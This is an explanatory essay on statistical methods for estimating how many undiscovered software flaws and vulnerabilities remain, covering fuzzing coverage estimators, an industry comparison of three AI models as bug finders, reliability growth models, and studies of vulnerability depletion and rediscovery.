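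Both errors appear in Böhme's larger test, which gave AFL ten 100-hour runs on each of six programs. For the video library FFmpeg, AFL had found an average of 2,420 paths after six hours, an estimated 72% of the total. That implies about 950 more, but AFL found only about 150 in the next 94 hours. For libjpeg-turbo, this time with a different driver, the estimated share after six hours was 95%, yet AFL then found 18% more paths. In one of the ten runs, the count levelled off at about 2,000 paths, then rose sharply to 2,500 after about 65 hours.

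libxml2, the XML library whose coverage curve had two phases in Böhme and Falk's experiment, never settled at all. The estimated total rose from roughly 8,900 paths after six hours to 11,600 after 100. When the runs continued to 800 hours, AFL passed the six-hour estimate by about 2,000 paths. The estimated share found stayed near two thirds from 48 to 100 hours, even though AFL found about a thousand more paths in between. A tester would at least have known that the search was unfinished.

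According to Böhme, the errors in the estimated totals shrank towards zero as the runs went on. But nobody knew the true totals, and Böhme measured each estimate against the one that the same formula gave at 100 hours, so the error had to reach zero by then whether or not the final estimate was right. The Good–Turing estimates passed a different check. Ten runs on the same program gave values within about a factor of ten of each other, while values for different programs differed by a factor of a thousand or more.

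### The search for a known answer

A proper test needs programs for which the right answer is known. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage* why such programs are scarce. Analysing a program's structure gives an upper limit on the code a fuzzer could reach, but no general method can decide whether a given piece of code is reachable. A precise and efficient way to determine how much is reachable would amount to solving software verification.

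Researchers have therefore used small programs and fuzzed them until nothing new appeared. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, object that estimators that succeed on small programs may not do so on large ones. They propose generating large artificial programs from formal grammars, with a known amount of code that no input can reach. They would then check whether the true maximum coverage lies within the 90% confidence interval of each of twelve estimators, including Chao's.

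Liyanage and colleagues' other test checks whether an estimator is consistent, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Estimators of this kind often divide a fuzzing run into periods, commonly of 15 minutes, and record which code the fuzzer reached in each. The length of the period is arbitrary, so an estimator is unreliable if its estimate changes much when the periods are 60 minutes instead. They planned to try this on 32 real programs, but their paper registers the plan before the experiments, so it doesn't report how the estimators did.

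A later paper by an overlapping team, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), reports that the bias from coverage feedback prevents accurate estimates of how much code a modern fuzzer can reach. It also examines a proposed remedy, trusting the estimate only once singletons no longer outnumber doubletons. In libjpeg-turbo, there were still more than twice as many singletons as doubletons after a day.

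Another possible remedy is to assume a mathematical form for the distribution of detection probabilities and fit it to the data. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) tried this with six families of distributions in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, and found that a better fit did not make the estimates better. They also note that the existing estimators, which assume no form, are often too high. So for a fuzzer that learns as it goes, even Chao's "lower bound" is not reliably below the true value.

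### Three AI models on the same code

The same formulas can be applied to AI models, counting each model as one try. In November 2026 the security company Echo published a comparison of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each model searched two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, using the same harness. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models produced 446 findings, which Echo cut to 121 distinct issues by removing repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach. Of these, 100 were found by only one of the three models, 20 by two and one by all three.

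With so few searchers, Chao's formula needs a correction factor of (t − 1)/t, where *t* is the number of searchers. For three it is 2/3, which gives

121 + (2/3) × 100²/(2 × 20) ≈ 288

On this estimate, the three models together found at most 42% of the issues they were capable of finding. The figure combines counts from three programs, which Echo hasn't published separately. Calculating a bound for each program and adding them up would generally give a higher total.

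An estimated 58% of a fourth model's finds would be new, or about 28 issues out of 48. The first three models made 143 finds, or about 48 each, counting a shared issue once for each model that found it. Of these finds, 100 were of issues that only one model found, so the simple Good–Turing ratio is 70%. That ratio applies to a model that follows two others, but the fourth would follow three. The small-sample formula in Böhme corrects for this and gives 58%. If many more than 288 issues exist, the share would be closer to 70%.

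These results are very sensitive to errors in the data. A false alarm usually comes from only one model, so it adds to the number of singletons, which the formula squares. Echo tried to exploit all 55 findings that the models had rated High or Critical. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that 31 kept their rating, 11 worked but did less damage than claimed, and 13 (24%) didn't work at all. If the same share of all 121 issues were false alarms, there would be about 30 of them.

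Other checks of AI findings have produced rates above and below this one. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 candidates from an earlier version of Mythos and judged that 9% were not real vulnerabilities. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Palo Alto Networks said its false-positive rate with several models was about 30% before it adapted them to the systems they were searching.

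| Assumption about Echo's data | Issues | Found by one model | Found by two | Chao's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 121 | 100 | 20 | 288 |
| 11 single finds are false (9%) | 110 | 89 | 20 | 242 |
| 30 single finds are false (about 24%) | 91 | 70 | 20 | 173 |
| 36 single finds are false (30%) | 85 | 64 | 20 | 153 |
| 10 pairs of single finds are the same flaw | 111 | 80 | 30 | 182 |

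Removing 30 issues from the list lowers the bound by 115. The table probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, since it assumes that the models never share a false alarm. Evidently they can. All three agreed on eight findings before filtering, and IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), a reprint of Echo's press release, reports that only one of those survived. The 24% is also uncertain, because GLM-5.3, one of the models being compared, wrote the exploits for the tests, and a badly written exploit can fail even when the flaw is real. Echo did not test the other 66 issues this way.

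The last row of the table shows the effect of missed duplicates, which occur because models describe and divide up problems differently. For *AI Models Differ in the Vulnerabilities They Find!*, Japan's AI Safety Institute had three models examine one program, and they reported 15, 13 and 13 issues. The institute attributes part of the first model's higher count to its listing similar problems separately for each place they occurred. Listing problems this way also makes it harder to tell when two models have found the same flaw.

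### Different models or different runs?

Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, concluded that another model will very likely find bugs that the first one missed. That may well be true, but another run of the first model might find them too. If there were 288 flaws and a single model had a one-in-six chance of finding any given one on each run, then in three runs it would find an average of 100 flaws once, 20 twice and 1.3 all three times. These are almost exactly Echo's numbers. Echo ran each model only once per project, so the comparison can't separate differences between models from the luck of a single run.

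Luck probably affects which flaws a model finds. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. For most models, pooling the three runs substantially increased the number found, because each run took a different path through the code. One flaw in Echo's study was found only by Mythos. According to Saggie, whom Smith quotes, GLM-5.3 didn't read the relevant code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was checking for a different type of attack. Either failure could be a lasting weakness of the model or a choice it would make differently on another run.

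The bound of 288 still holds despite randomness between runs, but the flaws it counts may be largely ones that the same three models would find if they ran again. If so, Echo's result reflects effort more than capability.

The models also aren't the random draws from a population of searchers that the formulas assume. All three used the same harness, so they may share blind spots, which would make the bound too low. If they specialise in different kinds of flaw, the bound could be too high, as in the capture–recapture example. A forecast for a "similar" fourth model is weak evidence about a much stronger one, or about a different way of organising the search. PentesterLab reports an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects in which agents that could coordinate and agents that worked independently found surprisingly few of the same vulnerabilities.

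Echo sells a product that runs several models to look for vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that one model isn't enough. Outsiders can't yet check its counts, because Echo is withholding the names of the three projects until their maintainers have dealt with the reports. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports that another security vendor, Contrast Security, also found little agreement between AI tools. The 5% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the findings were real, because false alarms alone could make agreement that low.

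### Flaws that leave no trace in the counts

Even with better data, no formula based on f₁, f₂ or the other counts can include flaws that none of the searchers used could detect, because those flaws add nothing to any count. In the example with eight flaws, the three searchers together find all eight. Two of the flaws are on one list, five are on two and one is on all three, so Chao's formula gives a total of about 8.3. It would still give 8.3 if the program had another thousand flaws that none of the three could detect.

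Many logic bugs are in this position for fuzzers. A logic bug breaks the implicit rules for how a program should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that this rarely causes the kind of failure that automated tools detect. A fuzzer whose only oracle is a crash detector could keep triggering such a bug while its estimate of residual risk kept falling.

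The same example shows how far off the estimates can be. After a million tries, searcher 1 has found even its rarest flaw about a hundred times. It has no singletons left, so the Good–Turing estimate of its residual risk is zero and Chao's formula gives a total of four flaws. Both estimates are correct for searcher 1, but searcher 2 then finds three more flaws.

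## What do software reliability models say about the flaws that remain?

The estimates in the previous section rely on repeat finds. Developers who test their own software often lack these, because they repair a flaw soon after it first causes a failure. But they know when the failures happened. A reliability growth model fits a curve to those times, then extends the curve to predict how often the program will fail later. Some models also estimate how many flaws remain. "Growth" refers to the program's reliability, which should improve with each repair.

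An input that makes a program fail once will normally do so every time until someone repairs the flaw, but nobody knows which inputs will come next or which of them trigger flaws. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, argue that this uncertainty makes probability unavoidable in reasoning about software failures.

### Curves that level off and curves that don't

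Jelinski and Moranda's model, from 1972, assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of flaws, *N*, and that all of them are equally easy to find. In the notation of *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, the failure rate after *n* repairs is

λ = φ(N − n)

where φ is a constant. Each repair therefore lowers the failure rate by the same amount. If a program has 100 flaws and φ is 0.01 per hour, it fails about once an hour at first and once every two hours when 50 flaws are left.

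Goel and Okumoto's model, from 1979, turns the same idea into a smooth curve for the number of flaws that testers can expect to find in *t* hours:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here *a* is the total number of flaws and *b* is the rate at which testers find each one. The curve levels off at *a*.

Musa and Okumoto's model, from 1984, has no total:

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

The failure rate starts at λ₀, and each repair lowers it by roughly the same percentage, set by θ. Early repairs therefore lower the rate most, as they would if the first flaws found caused the most failures. The rate never reaches zero, so the number of flaws found keeps rising, as in the logarithmic curves for fuzzers.

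The two formulas can give nearly the same results for a long time. The table uses a = 100 and b = 0.01 for the first formula, and λ₀ = 1 and θ = 0.0135 for the second.

| Hours of testing | Flaws found (Goel–Okumoto) | Flaws found (Musa–Okumoto) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 22 |
| 50 | 39 | 38 |
| 100 | 63 | 63 |
| 200 | 86 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 198 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 364 |

Over the first 100 hours, the curves are never more than about 1.2 flaws apart. Chance would typically move a count of 63 by about eight, so no statistical test could show which model was right. Even at 200 hours, the gap is about as large as the random variation. But by 1,000 hours, the first model predicts an average wait of 22,000 hours for the next flaw, and the second predicts less than 15 hours.

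Choosing the right model wouldn't solve the problem, because the total is hard to estimate even if the Goel–Okumoto formula is exactly correct. Suppose testers find *x* flaws in the first half of a test and *y* in the second half. The formula implies that y/x = e^(−bT/2), where *T* is the length of the whole test, and so

a = x²/(x − y)

The estimate depends on the difference between two counts. In the example, testers would find about 39 flaws in the first 50 hours and 24 in the next 50, which gives an estimated total of 101. Moving four flaws from the second half to the first would lower the estimate to 80, and moving four from the first to the second would raise it to 175. Shifts of that size are normal. In about one test in 40, the second half would yield at least as many flaws as the first, and the formula would give no finite total.

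### Flaws that appear once in 5,000 years

The assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find is also badly wrong for real programs. Edward Adams's 1984 study examined the design errors that customers reported in IBM software from 1975 to 1980. According to Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), a third of the reports concerned flaws that would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation.

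Customers ran into such rare flaws because many of them used the same software. A thousand machines running for five years add up to 5,000 years of use. A flaw that causes one failure every 5,000 years on average has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in that time.

Adams's data set is old, and Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that it is tiny. But Jones adds that it is one of the few public data sets that record how much people used the software, which IBM knew because it charged by machine usage. Most fault records don't include usage, so a falling number of reports could mean fewer flaws or fewer users.

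When flaws differ this much in rarity, a model that treats them alike can greatly underestimate how many remain. The fuzzing section's example had 100 flaws in ten groups of ten, with each group ten times rarer than the last. On average, the fuzzer finds 24.4 of them in its first 500 tries and another 3.0 in the next 500. Putting these numbers into the formula for *a* gives a total of 28 flaws. The Goel–Okumoto estimate would therefore be that less than one flaw was left, when nearly 73 were. The model treats the slowdown as a sign that few flaws remain, but discovery slowed because the fuzzer had run out of easy ones.

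### A limit on the failure rate

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, calculate how often a program could still fail after a given amount of use if its flaws were as troublesome as possible. The calculation requires only an estimate of *N*, the number of flaws at the start, and doesn't involve fitting a curve to failures.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, set out the derivation. Consider a flaw that causes λ failures per hour until someone repairs it. The chance that it survives *t* hours without causing a failure is e^(−λt). It can cause later failures only if it has survived, so its average contribution to the failure rate at time *t* is

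λe^(−λt)

This is small if λ is high, because testers have almost certainly found the flaw by then. It is also small if λ is low, because the flaw hardly ever causes trouble. To find the worst value in between, differentiate with respect to λ and set the result to zero:

e^(−λt) − λte^(−λt) = 0

The solution is λ = 1/t, which makes the flaw's contribution 1/(et), where *e* is about 2.718. No flaw can contribute more than that on average, so *N* flaws together can contribute at most

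N/(et)

Ladkin reports that good practice leaves less than one flaw per thousand lines in delivered software. At one per thousand, a program of 100,000 lines would start with 100 flaws. After 1,000 hours of use, its expected failure rate would be at most 100/(2.718 × 1,000), or 0.037 per hour, which is one failure every 27 hours. After 10,000 hours, the limit would be one failure every 272 hours. The best project for which Ladkin gives a figure had 0.04 flaws per thousand lines. At that rate, a program of the same size would start with four flaws, and the limit on its failure rate would be 25 times lower.

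The bound holds only if the mix of inputs stays the same and developers repair each flaw immediately after its first failure, without affecting the others. If a flaw typically causes *d* failures before they repair it, the bound is *d* times as high.

The bound is also quite pessimistic, because it assumes that every flaw has the worst possible failure rate at each moment. That rate falls from one per thousand hours after 1,000 hours to one per ten thousand after 10,000, so no program can match the bound throughout. In the example with 100 flaws whose failure rates are spread evenly over ten powers of ten, the program's failure rate after *t* tries is about 4.3/t, while the bound is 36.8/t. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield obtain a less pessimistic bound by assuming a particular spread of failure rates.

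None of this limits how many flaws are left. If 100 flaws each cause one failure per thousand hours, about 37 remain after the first thousand hours, and the program fails as often as the bound allows. If each causes one failure per billion hours, almost all 100 remain, but the program hardly ever fails. The second case is much better for someone using the program normally. But an attacker, or an AI model looking for vulnerabilities, doesn't choose inputs the way ordinary users do, and might find those flaws quite easily.

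### Reliability grows only as fast as testing

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, derived a similar limit in a different way and argued that large programs usually stay close to it. They put the failure rate after *t* tests at about k/t for some constant *k*, so the average time between failures is about t/k. Making a program ten times as reliable therefore takes ten times as much testing in total. This is the logarithmic law from the fuzzing section, expressed in terms of reliability.

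Brady and colleagues derive the limit using ideas from thermodynamics, with 1/t in the role of temperature. Their upper limit is fairly general, but their claim that real programs stay close to it depends on the flaws varying widely in difficulty. They accept that a program with only a few flaws would improve exponentially. As evidence of wide variation, they cite Adams's measurements, which they say show roughly equal numbers of flaws per power of ten among the rarer ones. However, this relies on interpreting Adams's tables differently from how Adams did.

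Their analysis also suggests that more flaws remain in rarely used code. With the evenly spread flaws of the earlier example, a component that runs in only one of every thousand tests would have about 30 more flaws left than an otherwise identical component that runs in every test. Yet the two would contribute equally to the program's failure rate, because the rarely used component runs so seldom. A searcher that targets rarely used code doesn't have to wait for ordinary tests to run it.

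The "Murphy's law" of the title is that testing removes the fewest flaws consistent with the tests. Flaws that the tests don't cover remain, and may appear when people start using the program differently.

### How well the models have predicted

Reliability growth models have had some success inside companies, where testing tends to be a well-defined process, but their wider reputation is poor. Chillarege (2024) says that industry's acceptance of the research is muted and that the field began by defining software reliability with a hardware mindset. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the defect detection rate, because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

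A large part of the problem is still the lack of usage data. In July 2026, Jones's blog Shape of Code (2026) described reliable fault prediction as almost impossible because it is hard to learn how many people use a program and what they do with it.

Vulnerabilities offer a more public test, since anyone can look up when they were published. Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (2005), fitted five models to the records of Windows 95, Windows XP and Red Hat Linux 6.2. Two were the Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto models with months in place of hours of testing. A third was their own logistic model, an S-shaped curve that solves

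dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

where Ω is the number of vulnerabilities found so far, *A* is a constant and *B* is the level at which the curve ends. Discovery is slow at first because few people use the system, speeds up as it becomes popular, and slows again as vulnerabilities become scarcer and people move to a newer version.

Windows XP had 88 known vulnerabilities at the time. Alhazmi and Malaiya judged from the p-values (1 is the best possible) that four of the five models fitted this record well, but those four models made very different long-run predictions.

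| Model | p-value for Windows XP | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily rising discovery rate | 0.99997 | no limit |
| Musa–Okumoto | 0.965 | no limit |
| Goel–Okumoto | 0.955 | 5,629 |
| Logistic | 0.918 | 107.5 |

The figure of 5,629 is suspicious because the Goel–Okumoto model gave nearly the same total for all three systems, which had 88, 50 and 118 known vulnerabilities. When the cumulative number of discoveries rises in an almost straight line, the data determine the product of *a* and *b* but not either separately. Any large total fits about equally well if *b* is small enough. The repeated value may come from where the fitting software started its search. At the fitted rate, it would have taken about 165 years to find half of Windows XP's supposed total.

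The logistic model was the only one that fitted Windows 95, whose curve had clearly flattened. It put the eventual total, *B*, at 49, one fewer than people had already found. Hardly anyone was still using the system by then, so searchers had little reason to look, and the estimate doesn't show that no vulnerabilities were left. The logistic model uses one curve for both the shrinking supply of vulnerabilities and the loss of interest, so we can't use *B* to work out how many flaws the program has.

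### Forecasts tested on later data

Because a model can fit past data well and still predict poorly, Nguyen and Massacci (2013) checked forecasts against later data in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*. They fitted eight models to the vulnerability record of each of 30 major releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari, starting six months after release and refitting with each new month of data. This produced 32,504 fitted curves.

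Even with constant refitting, the logistic model fitted well in only 39% of cases. The result was inconclusive in another 38%, and the model clearly didn't fit in the rest. It was still the best choice for releases between one and three years old. For younger releases, a straight line was best, but it has no limit and so gives no estimate of the total number of flaws. Massacci and Nguyen (2014), in *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models*, also favour the straight line. After about four years, no model met their standard for an adequate fit, and none of the six models they tested on forecasts could predict 24 months ahead.

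Nguyen and Massacci explain some of the trouble with older releases. By the time of their study, researchers had stopped looking for vulnerabilities in Firefox 2.0 and found them only as by-products of work on later versions. Vulnerabilities are also hard to count. For example, one security problem in Firefox 13 has a single entry in Mozilla's advisories but three in the US National Vulnerability Database.

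Both research teams tested fit by comparing each month's cumulative total with the model's curve. Their statistical test assumes independent observations, but each total includes all the earlier ones, so the p-values are unreliable for rejections and good fits alike. This doesn't affect the disagreement about Windows XP's total, which comes from the fitted curves.

Nguyen and Massacci rejected two models outright, including Anderson's, which applies the k/t law to vulnerabilities. They call its failure the first evidence that reliability and security obey different laws. That conclusion goes too far, because the law concerns the number of tests and they measured time in months. Suppose each tenfold increase in total effort reveals ten more vulnerabilities, and total effort grows tenfold every year. People will then find ten vulnerabilities every year, even though the law holds exactly. Without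 a record of effort, we can't determine from the browser data whether it does. The fuzzing experiments, which counted inputs, mostly supported logarithmic growth or something slower.

### When a new kind of searcher arrives

Most of these models assume that testing continues in the same way. If only the amount of testing changes, measuring effort instead of time can in principle correct for it. Alhazmi and Malaiya built a version of their model that measures effort as the total time people used the software across all their computers. They report that it fitted very well but needs data that can be very hard to collect.

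Measuring effort doesn't help when a more capable searcher takes over, because the model's parameters depend on the searcher as well as the program. In the Goel–Okumoto formula, *a* is the number of flaws that a given searcher can find and *b* is how quickly it finds them, so a new searcher has its own values for both.

After 1,000 hours, the testers in the earlier example have found all 100 flaws they can detect, and the fitted curve predicts an average wait of 22,000 hours for the next one. A new searcher might be able to detect 50 more flaws, with about a 1% chance of finding each of them in any given hour. It would then find the first after about two hours and 32 of them within 100 hours.

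The new searcher's curve levels off at 50, so it would also be a mistake to conclude from this burst that the Musa–Okumoto model was right and the flaws would never run out. A series of such searchers could keep the total rising for years even if each one ran out of flaws to find. The combined record wouldn't show whether the next searcher would also find new flaws.

Brady and colleagues observed something like this in their own work on software, though they give no figures. A debugging team would make quick progress and then reach diminishing returns, but another tester given the same software would often find several important bugs quite quickly. They conclude that a tester's results give almost no information about how the program will perform in a customer's hands, and that different testers should work in parallel instead of one after another. Littlewood and Strigini similarly write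 that a record of running without failure usually can't support a claim about how software will behave in another context, even a similar one.

A modeller can restart the curve with new parameters when a new searcher arrives. But fitting them requires failure data from that searcher, so the model can describe a burst of discoveries only after it has begun. Forecasts made without a formal model have the same weakness. The curl project had long experience with AI scanners when it made its May 2026 estimate, but it had no data from the searches that came afterwards, and the estimate proved too low within four months.

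## Did decades of human search use up the vulnerabilities in old code?

People searched widely used programs for vulnerabilities for decades before AI models were used for the task. If those programs started with few vulnerabilities, that search should have removed a large share of them, and new discoveries in old code should have become rarer. If they started with a great many, the search should have had little effect on how often people find new ones.

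### Sparse or dense?

The answer affects what a government should do with the vulnerabilities it finds. An intelligence agency that discovers one can tell the developer, who then repairs it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it for spying. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, argues that the right choice depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If they are sparse, each repair removes one that attackers could have used, and may already be using. If they are plentiful, the United States and China will mostly find different ones, so repairing the American finds hardly hinders Chinese attackers.

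Geer (2014), in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a keynote at the Black Hat security conference, framed the same question as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one vulnerability helps noticeably if there are six, but not if there are six thousand. Geer wanted the US government to corner the market in vulnerabilities and have them all fixed, which could work only if they are sparse. Geer also observed that people who look for vulnerabilities as a job, unlike hobbyists, don't share what they find. Every public count therefore leaves out an unknown number of discoveries.

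Schneier thought that vulnerabilities are plentiful but some are much easier to find than others, so different people often find the same ones. Heartbleed, a flaw in the cryptography library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days. An agency that keeps a vulnerability secret therefore can't rely on others not finding it, even if the total supply is huge. Schneier concluded that the government should fix almost all the vulnerabilities it finds.

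### Did finds in old code become rarer?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tried to settle the matter with data. The argument starts from the harm that disclosure itself does. Once a developer announces a vulnerability, attackers can use it against everyone who hasn't yet installed the repair. Call the cost of these attacks C_pub. A finder who stays silent avoids that cost unless a criminal finds the same vulnerability, which happens with probability p_r. In that case there is also an extra cost, C_priv, from attacks made before anyone else notices. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected harm only if

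p_r(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks add a quarter to the cost, p_r has to be above 80%.

Rescorla assumed that people find vulnerabilities in random order. A program with an almost endless supply would then have a p_r close to zero, and its discovery rate wouldn't fall as people found more. To look for a fall, Rescorla used the May 2003 version of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. The main test covered Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). A straight line fitted to each system's quarterly counts showed no statistically significant decline in any of the four. Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

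This is weaker evidence against depletion than it sounds. The fitted lines for FreeBSD and Red Hat fell by roughly 70% or more over about three years, but the vulnerability counts were so small that even a drop of that size could be chance. Rescorla claimed only that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate.

Pooling all the programs gave a clearer decline, but Rescorla warned that this exaggerates depletion because recently released programs can't yet have old vulnerabilities. Even so, the fitted curve implies that finding half of the vulnerabilities takes about 2.8 years. At that pace, keeping them secret postpones the harm for years, and economists give less weight to later harm. Rescorla calculated that disclosure would be worthwhile only if secret attacks raised the total cost by at least 12% at a discount rate of 3% a year, or by at least 52% at a rate of 12%. He recommended moving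 some effort from finding vulnerabilities to repairing machines faster, but made an exception for research into new classes of flaw.

The best-known evidence for depletion comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. Ozment (2005) found signs of depletion in version 2.2, but warned that models without depletion might fit the data too. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter then followed the system for seven and a half years from the release of version 2.3 in May 1998, and traced each vulnerability through the source code to find when it had entered. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 were already in version 2.3. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, too large a drop to attribute to chance.

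Ozment and Schechter also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities, but this figure is hard to interpret. Of the seven reliability models they tried, only Musa's logarithmic model passed their tests, and it gives no total for calculating a percentage. The fit does show a slowdown, from one expected report every 20 days to one every 42. In his dissertation, Ozment later rejected discovery models for this data because some discoveries depended on others, but he still found that the discovery rate was falling.

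OpenBSD's developers had audited the code before the study began and fixed numerous vulnerabilities without reporting them. Version 2.3 still contained at least 87 more, so an intensive search by people who knew the code well had missed many of its vulnerabilities.

The slowdown seems to have lasted. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the record to 2020 and added 114 vulnerabilities from the next fourteen and a half years. That is about eight a year, compared with nearly 19 in Ozment and Schechter's count. Shi and colleagues also report that vulnerabilities per line of code fell over successive releases, although new code wasn't consistently safer than old code. Some of that fall may be temporary, since people have had less time to find the flaws in recent releases.

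### Old flaws in new releases

If people find the easy flaws first, discovery should be fastest just after a release. Clark, Frei and colleagues tested this on 700 releases of 38 popular programs in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010). The median wait for the first exploitable vulnerability was 110 days. In 62% of releases, that wait was longer than the wait from the first vulnerability to the second, compared with about 50% expected if the discovery rate were constant.

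Clark and colleagues call this the honeymoon effect, and suggest that attackers need time to become familiar with a new release. The effect depends on what counts as a first vulnerability. Some releases contained flaws already disclosed in earlier versions. When they included these flaws, the median ratio of the first wait to the second fell from 1.54 to 1.0, so the typical release had no honeymoon.

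They also found that 77% of first vulnerabilities affected earlier versions of the same program. People had searched those versions and missed these flaws, so the flaws were probably not easy to find. But this doesn't show that many flaws remained, because most of the code in a new release is usually old.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues measured the ages of flaws on a larger scale, using 5,914 CVEs from 11 open-source projects. They used each flaw's fix and the project's version history to estimate when the flaw had entered the code, and checked the method on 1,171 CVEs whose origins were known. The average flaw stayed in the code for about four years. Project averages ranged from about two years in the browser Chromium to nearly nine in the network tool Tcpdump.

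Flaws repaired in later years tended to be older, by about 43 days for each year that passed. Alexopoulos and colleagues think developers probably add flaws at least as fast as they repair them. They reject the more optimistic explanation that developers now repair flaws faster than they add them, leaving mostly old ones to find. That should have changed the shape of the age distribution, which stayed exponential.

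However, the average age of discovered flaws can rise even if nothing about the code or the search changes. Suppose developers add flaws at a steady rate, and each flaw has the same chance of discovery at any age and lasts five years on average before someone finds it. When the project is five years old, the flaws people find will be 2.1 years old on average, because none can be older than the project. The average reaches 3.4 years after ten years and 4.6 after twenty, a rise of about 44 days a year over the second decade. This example isn't fitted to the data, but it shows that a rising average age needn't mean that the supply of flaws is running out or that code is getting worse.

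Open-source projects began using coverage-guided fuzzers widely around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average age of memory flaws in Linux to rise at first, as fuzzers found old ones, and then to fall, but they saw neither change.

### Why the studies disagree

Rescorla studied different programs from Ozment and Schechter, so both results could be right. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no clear trend in security bugs across projects, but strong upward and downward trends within individual projects.

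The result can also depend on whether a study dates flaws by discovery or by origin. Ozment and Schechter's data include both dates. This table counts the OpenBSD vulnerabilities that were found while each version was current.

| Origin of the vulnerability | Versions 2.3 to 2.9 | Versions 3.0 to 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Already in version 2.3 | 55 | 32 |
| Later code | 18 | 35 |
| Total | 73 | 67 |

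The second period is about half a year longer than the first. Finds in the original code fell sharply, but finds in newer code made up most of the difference, so the search as a whole was almost as productive as before. A program can keep yielding vulnerabilities at a steady rate while fewer remain in its oldest code. Rescorla's database made old and new flaws harder to tell apart because it often listed only the recent versions that someone had checked, so an old flaw could look new.

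None of these studies measured search effort, so a loss of interest could explain the decline in OpenBSD, and a growing number of searchers could have hidden a decline in Windows NT. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing vulnerability fixes to Mozilla's code changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This could mean that effort drives the counts, or that more vulnerabilities require more people to fix them.

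### How often do two people find the same flaw?

A second test is rediscovery, or how often two searchers find the same flaw. As in capture–recapture, this should happen more often when there are fewer flaws to find.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) put the overall rediscovery rate in their data at 12.7%, with a range from 10.8% for Chrome (2009–2017) to 21.9% for Android (2016–2017). Earlier estimates were between 1% and 9%. The paper's figures replaced somewhat different ones that Herr and colleagues had published a few months before, including a rate of 19.6% for 2016. In that earlier publication, they suggested that the US government might have first found and kept secret up to a third of the zero-day vulnerabilities (those the developer doesn't yet know about) detected in use each year.

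In the same year, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of vulnerabilities that their finders had kept private. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. The security company Flashpoint cites another RAND result, an average of 6.9 years from private discovery to public disclosure. A constant rate of 5.7% a year would imply an average of about 17 years, so neither figure should be treated as precise.

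The two studies differ by more than the gap between 12.7% and 5.7% suggests, because RAND's rate covers a whole year. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original vulnerability's disclosure, so people were evidently finding some of the same flaws at almost the same time.

One likely reason is that Herr and colleagues studied popular programs, in which many people search for flaws and report them, often using similar tools. RAND's vulnerabilities came from people who wanted to keep using them and so had reason to prefer flaws that others would struggle to find. RAND's method also couldn't detect a second finder who kept quiet, so a vulnerability that two governments both kept secret would count as undiscovered until someone disclosed it. Herr and colleagues' study was limited too, because when developers repair a vulnerability quickly, a second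 person has little time to find it.

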